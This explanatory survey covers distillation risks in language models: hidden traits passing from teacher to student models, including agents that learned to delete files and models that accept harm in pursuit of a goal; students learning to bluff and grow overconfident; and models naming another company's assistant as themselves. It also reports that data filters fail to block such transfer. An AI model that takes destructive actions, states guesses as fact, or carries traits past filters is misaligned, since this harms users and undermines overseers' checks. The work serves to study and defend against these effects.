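A small classifier of handwritten digits demonstrates the effect. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify images of digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher then learns to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Afterward, the student recognizes digits well above chance, although it never trained on images of digits.

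### An agent that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested for the effect in AI agents, which act by calling software tools. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, until it developed a strong habit of deleting. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. They removed every plan that contained a word such as "delete" or "purge", then used a language model to look for any they had missed. On average, 145 plans remained, totaling fewer than 1,600 words. A typical plan uses a reporting tool to record the results of a load test.

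They trained a fresh copy of Llama on these plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks that it could handle either by deleting something or by taking a reversible step, such as archiving it. (One task in the paper's first version was to deal with a suspicious file.) The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

The researchers also trained two control students. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on tasks in the same format as the deletion tasks, but with reversible actions. The table also includes a test in which the agents worked over several turns.

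| Model | Destructive action first, single turn (%) | Destructive action, several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Control, random harmless tasks | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Control, same format with reversible actions | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 35.5 | 33.9 |

The student was well above both controls. Judging by the first control, the teacher's habit added about 19 points in the single-turn test; judging by the second, it added about 29. The higher estimate may overstate the effect, since the second control's teacher preferred reversible actions and could have passed on its caution. But that can't fully explain the difference between the estimates, because the second control was more destructive than the first in the multi-turn test.

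The results behind this average ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, depending on the random seed. The lowest is below the average for the first control, so a developer who ran the experiment only once could easily have concluded that nothing had transferred.

After learning from the 8-billion-parameter teacher, a smaller student, Llama-3.2-3B, took destructive actions in 40.9% of the multi-turn tasks, a smaller increase from its starting rate of 25.0%. The paper's first version reported much larger effects. The main student's rate was 100%, compared with 5% for the original model, and a Qwen student of the same Llama teacher went from 20% to 100%. That version used only 20 test tasks, and its keyword filter removed about 15% of the plans, compared with 64% removed in the later version. The additional test tasks and stricter filtering could both have contributed to the drop.

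The researchers also tested a different habit, setting file permissions too loosely, on TerminalBench, a set of 89 realistic command-line tasks. The student used the permissions command in 26 tasks and began with an overly loose setting in two of them. The original model did so in none of 85 tasks. If the two models were equally careful, there would be about a 5% chance that both lapses came from the student. Because of that and because this was a single run, the result is only a hint that the habit survives in realistic work.

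Even with the word "delete" removed, the teacher's plans still differed from the original model's. For the load-test task, the original Llama wrote a two-step plan that ended by archiving the report, while the teacher wrote one curt sentence. A student trained on many such examples could learn to skip careful steps like archiving. If so, the flaw was partly visible in the data, because those steps were missing.

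### Correct answers from a careless teacher

The most relevant experiment for capability-focused distillation is in *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026). They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both copies and the original then answered science and mathematics questions. They kept only correct answers to questions that all three versions could answer correctly, then trained three students from other models on this data.

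They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which an agent has to choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm. The table shows the share of harmful options avoided by each of the two students with the largest differences.

| Student | Risk-accepting teacher (%) | Original Qwen3-32B (%) | Risk-avoiding teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
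| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

Since the questions were the same and all the answers were correct, the differences must come from how the teachers wrote. Granite is an IBM model, so a shared starting point can't explain its result. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites other work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects, as Tang and Yen's did.

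The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model and almost absent with Granite. The students had become more willing to accept harm while working toward a goal, but no more willing to fulfil harmful requests. On HarmBench, the Qwen2.5 student of the risk-accepting teacher answered 20.5% of harmful requests, compared with 21.0% for the student of the original teacher.

On-policy distillation also transferred the trait. Students of the two altered teachers differed by about 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite. This method uses no teacher-written text that could be filtered.

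### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model. The table shows how often their Qwen students named the teacher's favorite animal at different ranks, or sizes of that addition.

| Animal | Before training (%) | Rank 8 (%) | Rank 32 (%) | Rank 128 (%) | Rank 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
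| Wolf | 8.9 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

The effect rises and then disappears as the rank grows, and it also disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They suggest that a small addition can't easily memorize the teacher's numbers, so it finds a shortcut that reproduces them by way of the preference. (Their appendix lists only one learning rate, 0.0002, which is normal for LoRA but high for training all the weights. If they used it for both, a gentler run might give a different result.)

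The prompt mattered just as much. The wolf student in the table had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which says that the model is Qwen and was created by Alibaba Cloud. Without that prompt, the student's rate at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Switching off the LoRA addition at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. This resembles the effect of chat templates on refusals in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments.

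Dang and colleagues trained the agents that learned to delete using LoRA at rank 16, so their effect might also disappear with full fine-tuning. But they found their main effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where Nief and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning at any rank, so the number experiments can't account for it. Ordinary generalization is a likelier explanation for much of the effect, because short plans about records and reports resemble the test tasks much more closely than lists of numbers resemble a question about animals. Ordinary generalization doesn't depend on LoRA, so a run with full fine-tuning would help test this explanation.

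*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports the number effect in a Llama model too. Adding random noise to the teacher's and student's weights increased the effect by a factor of 1.3.

It is also too strong to call hidden transfer in general an artifact of LoRA. Training the digit classifier updates its ordinary weights, without LoRA. Blank and colleagues used OLMo's standard DPO settings, which don't include LoRA, and the officially released model shows the same rise in sycophancy. Tang and Yen's students did use LoRA-style additions, so LoRA could still explain their result. For lists of numbers, though, Nief and colleagues make a good case that the effect is fragile.

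### Which tokens carry the trait?

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes an unrelated number such as "087" more likely. A language model scores each token $a$ by multiplying its internal state $h$ by a list of weights $w_a$. If the state moves a distance $\delta$ in the direction of "owl", the score of "087" changes by

$$\delta\; w_{\text{owl}} \cdot w_{087}$$

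A vocabulary has far more tokens than $h$ has dimensions, so these products can't all be zero. A teacher whose outputs favor owls would therefore write certain numbers slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also come to favor owls more.

Madl's experiments support this for traits that consist of a single word. He removed a company's name from the training loss, but the student's probability of writing the name still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40 on average. When he set the name's weights at right angles to those of its neighbors, the effect fell sharply, while random changes of the same size made no difference. Students also acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy when he left the words that mark agreement and correction out of the loss, but this trait seemed to be in the network's inner layers rather than in its vocabulary.

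Schrodi and colleagues looked for where in the data the trait shows. If two teachers with different favorite animals continue the same list, they choose the same next token almost everywhere. They called the few exceptions divergence tokens, and leaving these out of the loss largely stopped the trait from passing to the student. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly found that in data from teachers with a trait, just five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70% of the difference the trait made to the text's probability.

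Tang and Yen also tried leaving out divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of the tokens in their reasoning data. This reduced the gap between students of the two altered teachers from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite, but only from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce the gap. The divergence tokens were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", and only some occurrences of each word were divergence tokens, so a list of banned words wouldn't work.

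### What can a filter guarantee?

A filter can remove all the training data it detects as harmful, which prevents a student from copying that text. But to guarantee that the student doesn't inherit a hidden trait, the filter would have to make the data statistically the same as what a teacher without the trait would have written.

Checking examples one at a time can't establish that. Let $q_1$ be the distribution of filtered examples from a teacher with the trait, and $q_0$ the distribution from an otherwise identical teacher without it. For $n$ independent examples, the average evidence about which teacher wrote them, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, is

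$$n\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_1 \,\|\, q_0)$$

If the divergence is 0.001, one example provides almost no evidence of the trait, and even a perfect reviewer would have to pass it. Over 40,000 examples the total is 40, which corresponds to odds of more than $10^{17}$ to 1. A student won't necessarily learn the trait from this evidence.

Dong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained students on numbers generated by teachers that each had a different favorite animal, 16 in all. The teacher's favorite stood out in only two cases with 1,000 examples, but in 14 with 40,000. With small datasets, students often learned to prefer a similar animal, such as lions when the teacher loved tigers. The improvement also appeared when the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed and increased only the number of distinct examples, so repetition didn't explain it. All the students were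 trained with LoRA.

Filters that select data by its influence on the student, rather than by its content, have had mixed results. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each token or example contributed to a student's favorite animal, then removed the largest contributors. Their best method worked well for some combinations of model and animal and poorly for others, with no clear pattern. Removing divergence tokens usually worked better, but a developer needs copies of the teacher with other traits to find them, and so has to know roughly what to look for. When Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for OLMo's sycophancy, the sycophancy didn't fall. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the effect, and the filtered data still contained enough.

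Changing the data's surface features doesn't reliably help either. Tang and Yen had three other models paraphrase the teachers' answers, and every student of the risk-avoiding teacher still avoided more harm than its counterpart. The paraphrasing models sometimes added their own biases. In *A balloon effect* (2026), fixing the features of the numbers that seemed to carry a trait didn't remove the teacher's influence on the student.

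Filtering can even add information about the teacher. The filter Dang and colleagues used removed nearly two thirds of the deletion-prone teacher's plans. The remaining set of tasks depended on where that teacher had mentioned deleting, so the selection itself may have reflected the teacher's tendency to delete.

Developers therefore need to test the teacher before distillation and the student afterward, ideally alongside a second student whose teacher lacks the suspected trait. The tests should cover more than refusals, which barely changed in the experiments with the evil and risk-accepting teachers. Developers also need to test a student trained on the full dataset, because a small pilot can show no flaws even when the final model will have them.

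## Does a student learn to bluff when its teacher knows more than it does?

A teacher's answers can be true and free of hidden traits and still teach a student to make things up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared what a language model learns in pretraining to a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. Suppose the training data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "sci-fi". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from the facts it has. But if the data include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", a model that never came across that film learns to name a film whether or not it has the fact.

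In distillation, the teacher is usually a larger model that knows more than the student. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca recipe, would hallucinate (state false things as fact) more often.

### A hundred questions

Suppose the teacher knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions, and the student knows 60 of those 90. The teacher answers its 90 correctly and says "I don't know" to the other 10. On the 60 questions that both can answer, the student learns to use its own knowledge. On the 10 that neither can answer, it learns to admit ignorance. On the remaining 30, it learns to bluff, because the training data contain confident answers that it can't work out.

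The student could simply memorize those 30 answers, which would be harmless, but developers want training to carry over to new questions. Of the 40 questions that the student can't answer, 30 come with a confident answer and 10 with "I don't know". If the student can't tell these two groups apart, the best it can do is use the same probabilities for all 40:

$$p^* = \arg\min_p \Big[-\sum_{i \in U} \log p(y_i)\Big], \qquad p^*(y) = \frac{n_y}{|U|}$$

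Here $U$ is the set of questions the student can't answer, $y_i$ is the teacher's reply to question $i$, and $n_y$ is the number of times the reply $y$ occurs. On these questions, the student therefore says "I don't know" with a probability of 10/40, or 25%, and makes up an answer the rest of the time. On 100 new questions of the same kind, it would answer 90 and decline 10, like its teacher. If one guess in ten is right, 63 of its answers would be true and 27 would be false. A student that said "I don't know" to all 40 questions it couldn't answer would give 60 true answers and no false ones.

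Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already made a more general version of the argument. Let $h$ be a fact that the teacher knows and the student doesn't. The student's best imitation of the teacher is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, h)$$

where $P(h \mid x)$ is how likely each version of the fact seems from the question alone. This amounts to picking a plausible $h$ at random and then writing as if it were known to be true. When someone asks for an obscure painter's year of birth, the student picks a likely year and states it as flatly as the teacher states the real one. Gao notes that the failure is silent, since a guess looks the same as knowledge. The problem isn't limited to facts, either. A student that is worse at mental arithmetic than its teacher would still copy the teacher's habit of rarely using a calculator.

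A student can also learn to deny knowledge it has if it knows things its teacher doesn't. Suppose the teacher can answer 90 of 100 questions, and the student can answer 55 of those and 5 of the other 10. The student is then trained to reply "I don't know" to five questions it could have answered, which developers could easily mistake for honesty. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg predicted both bluffing and this error in open models trained on GPT outputs.

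Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper found fewer hallucinations after fine-tuning. But that paper counted details that models made up in tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, while Schulman's argument concerns questions a model must answer from memory. The other objection, which only experiments can settle, was that training all of a model's weights should simply add "Solo" to the facts it knows.

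### Style without facts

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users shared online with some 37,000 answers from other public sources. Crowd workers compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's.

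The students' knowledge didn't improve to match. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on this test.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The fall after broad training fits Schulman's prediction, but Gudibande and colleagues suspected a different cause, a clash between chatty training data and the format of the test. The last row is also awkward for the argument. ChatGPT's answers to those 6,000 questions presumably contained many facts that LLaMA lacked, yet scores rose. Because the test gives no credit for "I don't know", though, a student could bluff more often and still score higher. The study shows that students can copy ChatGPT's confidence without its knowledge, but it doesn't show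 that the unknown facts were to blame. (The students also became less toxic and learned to decline requests in ChatGPT's manner, so the style they copied included some safety.)

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the unknown facts directly. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, 170 times and called the answer unknown if the model never produced it. They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on new questions. Its accuracy, in percent, closely followed a straight line:

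$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Learning new facts therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning familiar ones raised it. Learning new facts even reduced accuracy on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data.

The harm appeared late because the model learned unknown facts slowly. When the researchers stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the unknown facts had done no harm. After 50 passes over only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on facts it had reliably known before training was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the earlier stopping point. DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill students for only two or three passes, so they may have avoided most of this harm.

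The damage also differs somewhat from what Schulman predicted. He was concerned with guesses on questions a model can't answer, while much of the loss here was on questions the model used to get right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes instead that new facts interfere with similar facts already stored. After a model learned that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new place had a code name, Loc_fcfb42, learning that it was in Greece caused no such errors, even with many new facts. If the model had been developing a general habit of guessing, the errors should have appeared with both kinds of name. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant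 contexts.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing for bluffing. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, varying only the answers to questions that were unfamiliar to the model. Those answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one dataset and split equally between B and C in the other. As the formula for $p^*$ predicts, when the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

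They then trained three models on trivia questions. The first saw the true answer to every question, and gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second saw "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, and gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third saw just as many "I don't know" answers, but placed at random, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate.

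The third model is the best evidence for the mirror case. A teacher's "I don't know" replies reflect the limits of its own knowledge, so the less that knowledge overlaps with the student's, the more random the replies are relative to what the student knows. Kang and colleagues used the dataset's own answers instead of a teacher's, but the training loss is the same whoever wrote the answers.

### Measuring overconfidence

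The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by how confident the model is, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Take the student that answered 90 questions, and suppose it gives 100% confidence for the 60 answers it knows and 90% for its 30 guesses. The first bin has no error. In the second, only 10% of the answers are right, so the gap is 0.8, and

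$$\text{ECE} = \frac{60}{90}\times 0 + \frac{30}{90}\times 0.8 \approx 0.27$$

If the student instead gave 70% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, since 63 of the 90 answers (70%) were right. But nobody could tell from that confidence which answers were guesses. Researchers therefore also need to check whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), ten small students of GPT-2 were all more certain than their teacher, and their probabilities fell within a narrower range. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) suggests one reason: the more certain the teacher is, the more the student concentrates on the likeliest outputs and neglects the rest. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that students can also inherit overconfidence. Reinforcement learning had left their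 teachers unable to recognize uncertainty, and the students showed the same failure, mostly on questions that depend on recalling facts. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) argues that training on a teacher's full probabilities can instead reduce hallucination, but this depends on the teacher being well calibrated.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compared students with their starting models in more detail. They used on-policy distillation, and the teacher was the same model with extra material in its prompt, such as an expert's solution. The student saw only the question, so that material was the teacher's only advantage. Each model had to state its confidence after answering. The table shows the change from starting model to student under one of the two training methods. The last column shows how often a right answer received strictly higher confidence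 than a wrong one.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | ECE | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 → 49.1 | 0.897 → 0.972 | 0.587 → 0.486 | 0.307 → 0.387 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7 → 67.6 | 0.971 → 0.996 | 0.324 → 0.321 | 0.396 → 0.085 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8 → 45.2 | 0.831 → 0.882 | 0.492 → 0.429 | 0.488 → 0.397 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4 → 67.6 | 0.911 → 0.981 | 0.367 → 0.304 | 0.351 → 0.503 |

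Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that distillation made overconfidence worse. Confidence rose in all four rows, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank and calibration error fell. Results worsened only in the last column, and only in two of the four rows. On tool use, the Qwen student was almost always close to 100% confident, which made its confidence nearly useless for spotting mistakes.

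Their theoretical argument is stronger. A teacher that has seen the solution is right more often than the student will be, so its certainty is the wrong target for a student that hasn't seen it. To see what matching the teacher's probabilities does, suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and that judging from the question alone, A has an 80% chance of being right. The teacher has seen the solution and gives 99% to whichever answer is correct. The student has to settle on one set of probabilities for both cases. Under forward KL, the best choice is the average of the teacher's probabilities, which gives A about 79% and is close to the truth. Under reverse KL, which Zhang and colleagues used, the best choice is

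$$p(a \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_z[\log q(a \mid x, z)]\big)$$

where $z$ is the material that only the teacher sees. This gives A 94%, so the student is overconfident even if training works perfectly. Confidence stated in words can go wrong under either loss. If the teacher nearly always writes "99%", the student learns to write it too.

An ordinary teacher's extra knowledge is in its weights instead of its prompt. The student has no access to that knowledge either, so the same reasoning should apply, but this experiment didn't test this case.

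### Do distilled reasoning models hallucinate more?

Most students tested do, but the knowledge gap is only one possible reason. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) tested reasoning models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. Models trained only by distillation lost accuracy on average, although DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student gained slightly on TriviaQA, from 74.1% to 75.2%. Four models trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning improved on both. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), R1-Distill models hallucinated far more than Instruct models of the same size on three other benchmarks. As with refusals, most of those Instruct models aren't the students' starting models.

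*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey, warns that such comparisons can't identify the cause because the data, rewards and training methods all change together. The students may have inherited the fault from R1, which hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 on all six tests of long factual answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). Poor reasoning is another possible cause. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* examined 200 cases by hand and traced most errors to incorrect reasoning steps.

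Some bluffing arises without a teacher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining alone produces confident errors. In a talk on the same work, co-author Santosh Vempala added that later training makes this worse by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

The knowledge-gap argument is therefore well supported for short factual questions, where Kang and colleagues changed the training answers and the model's guesses changed with them. It is no more than plausible for distilled reasoning models, because DeepSeek's training examples were mostly mathematics and code, which seldom depend on obscure facts. DeepSeek also kept only correct solutions, so its students would rarely have seen a failed attempt, and this could have made them overconfident for a different reason. A direct test would sort a teacher's answers by whether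 the starting model already knows them, train one student on each set, and compare how often the two students make up answers to questions that neither can answer.

### Matching the answers to the student

The simplest remedy is to remove the answers that the student doesn't know. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the model performed as well as before at the best stopping point and lost little with longer training. But sorting their dataset took more than 15 million model runs, and long answers that mix known and unknown facts are much harder to sort. Strict filtering can also lower accuracy, which was 40.5% after training only on facts the model always got right, compared with 43.6% after training on facts it got right some of the time.

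Filtering also removes the questions that could teach the student to admit ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues therefore kept these questions and changed their answers to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The table shows the results across all the test questions.

| Training answers to unknown questions | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
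|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

Wrong answers fell by about 35 points and right ones by about 7. Most people would accept that in a medical assistant, but perhaps not where wrong answers do little harm. Given what happened to Kang and colleagues' third model, developers should choose which answers to replace by testing the student, not by copying the teacher's "I don't know" replies.

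Reinforcement learning can teach the same thing without new answers. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays when

$$2p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.6$$

Models trained with these rewards increasingly declined as questions became unfamiliar. When declining also cost 3 points, guessing always paid, and the models guessed.

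For longer texts, developers usually need a second model to score the answers, and a knowledge gap can affect that model too. Kang and colleagues trained one scorer on text from GPT-3.5, and it gave far too much credit to claims about unfamiliar subjects. They trained another on text from Llama 2 7B, the model both scorers were built from. With the first scorer, 53% of the facts in the final model's biographies were true, compared with 64% with the second. For summaries of films and books, the figures were 54% and 80%.

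Developers can also rewrite the training answers to fit what the student already knows. Gekhman and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who found that a model fine-tuned on text from a pretrained model was more factual than one fine-tuned on text written using retrieved documents. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) keep the expert's answer but use the model itself, with that answer in its prompt, as the teacher. The student learns to match the probabilities this teacher gives to each word. Students trained this way learned new tasks better than with ordinary fine-tuning and generally lost less of their other abilities. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* also found that self-distillation reduced the interference between new and old facts. But Zhang and colleagues warn about teachers that have the answer in their prompt,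 so a student could keep its old knowledge and still be overconfident.

On-policy distillation doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the teacher still judges the student's text using knowledge the student lacks. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adapts it by having a stronger teacher train the student to judge how reliable its own claims are and commit only to those it can support. Another adaptation, *Distilling What Matters* (2026), skips training updates when the teacher appears less reliable than the student. This prevents the student from copying a poor teacher's certainty, but it doesn't help when the teacher knows more.

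Zhang and colleagues deal with that case by teaching the student the teacher's answer but replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. They measure that rate by having the student attempt each question several times, usually eight. The replacement lowered ECE in all four rows of the earlier table, to between 0.176 and 0.266, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. For Qwen on tool use, the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.085 to 0.555. On science questions, however, the same model became underconfident, averaging 38% confidence with 50% accuracy.

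The method works best when software can check the answers, because otherwise developers have to estimate the success rate from how well the student's attempts agree with the teacher. The benefit also shrinks on unfamiliar subjects. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on tool use and tested it on chemistry, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.358, compared with 0.599 without the correction. That is still far too high to rely on the model's stated confidence.

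## Why do some models say they are another company's assistant?

Models that say they are another company's assistant usually learned that assistant's name from their training data. The developer may have added text containing the name on purpose, by distilling the other model, or collected it from the web by accident. The name alone rarely shows which of these happened. The other company's assistant may also have written the answer itself.

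The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3. Shortly after its release in December 2024, users noticed it calling itself ChatGPT. Neowin, a technology news site, quotes a test by the AI researcher Lucas Beyer in which V3 claimed to be ChatGPT in 5 of 8 answers and gave its own name in the other 3. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 86%. V3 also told some of GPT-4's jokes. According to EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, users who asked about DeepSeek's API, the interface other software uses to access the model, got instructions for OpenAI's.

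*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists examples that predate V3. For example, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, and Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to confirm that OpenAI had developed it. iFlytek denied that Spark was a relabeled ChatGPT and blamed public training data that mentioned OpenAI.

Newer models also claim to be another company's assistant. *Just Ask*, published in January 2026, reports that 11 of the 41 models it tested named the wrong developer. Those that named Anthropic included models from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States and Mistral in France, so this isn't limited to Chinese models. China-US Focus describes a 2026 case in which Kimi, the assistant of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, called itself Claude.

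### What each explanation predicts

If a developer trains a student on another assistant's answers, some of those answers will probably contain the assistant's name, and the student learns to repeat it. The same can happen without distillation, because developers pretrain models on web pages, which include many ChatGPT conversations that people have posted.

Two experts disagreed about which of these had happened to V3, according to a summary of TechCrunch's story by unwire.pro, a Hong Kong technology site. Mike Cook of King's College London thought the training data probably contained a lot of ChatGPT's text. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubted that accidental exposure would produce such close imitation, even with so much AI-written text online.

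A missing system prompt makes either problem easier to see. Companies often name the assistant in this prompt, but researchers using an API may not send one. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that, without one, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also could not reliably identify themselves. Four reasoning models did much better, with 4 confused answers in 320 trials. In one of those answers, o4-mini called itself Claude Instant, an old and fairly weak Anthropic model that would be an unlikely choice of teacher. A missing prompt explains why the error goes uncorrected, but not why the model names a particular company.

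Finally, a company could relay a user's question to another company's model and present the reply as its own. The table lists possible ways to tell these explanations apart.

| Explanation | Would the downloaded weights give the wrong name? | Which name? | Would the model's other writing resemble that assistant's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate distillation | Yes | The teacher's | Yes, often closely |
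| Chatbot text from the web | Yes, especially before assistant training | Probably the most widely quoted assistant's | Perhaps slightly |
| Missing system prompt | Yes, until someone supplies a prompt with the right name | Whichever the training data made likely | Not for this reason |
| Relayed requests | No | The name of the model that answered | Yes, but only in relayed answers |

### When Claude wrote the answer

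On September 10, 2026, Anthropic accused two companies of relaying. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It says Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models, so a relayed answer could also serve as distillation data.

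The report alleges that DeepSeek was more selective, checking incoming requests for signs that the user was using a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode and forwarding some of those users' requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi of running its users' conversations through Claude to make training data, but found no sign that Xiaomi showed those users Claude's answers.

Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has confirmed or publicly denied this in the coverage that followed. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't answer a query sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Later that month, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*,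 adds that regulators had questioned staff at both and had not decided on any penalty. (Stan also writes that all seven companies in Anthropic's report had relayed customers' requests. The report accuses only Moonshot and DeepSeek of serving Claude's answers.)

Anthropic competes with these companies, and the public has to take its attribution of the accounts largely on trust. Anthropic is better placed to count the requests that reached Claude than to know what appeared on a Kimi user's screen. The investigation shows that the Chinese authorities took the allegation seriously, but it doesn't confirm the allegation.

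If the relaying allegation is right, a Kimi user whose question "who are you?" was relayed to Claude could have received the true answer "Claude". The company, not the model, would have misinformed the user. Relaying can't explain why a model gives the wrong name when researchers run its weights themselves. Anthropic's relaying cases also date from 2026, so they aren't evidence about what V3 did in 2024.

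### Counting wrong names

Li and colleagues asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about identity and found 7 of them (26%) confused. They stopped questioning a model at its first mistake, so a model that erred once counted the same as one that erred constantly. Some of their categories of confusion, such as claiming an ability the model lacks, don't involve another company. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The text lists 2 of the 12 proprietary models as confused, a table lists 3, and elsewhere the overall total is 6 instead of 7.

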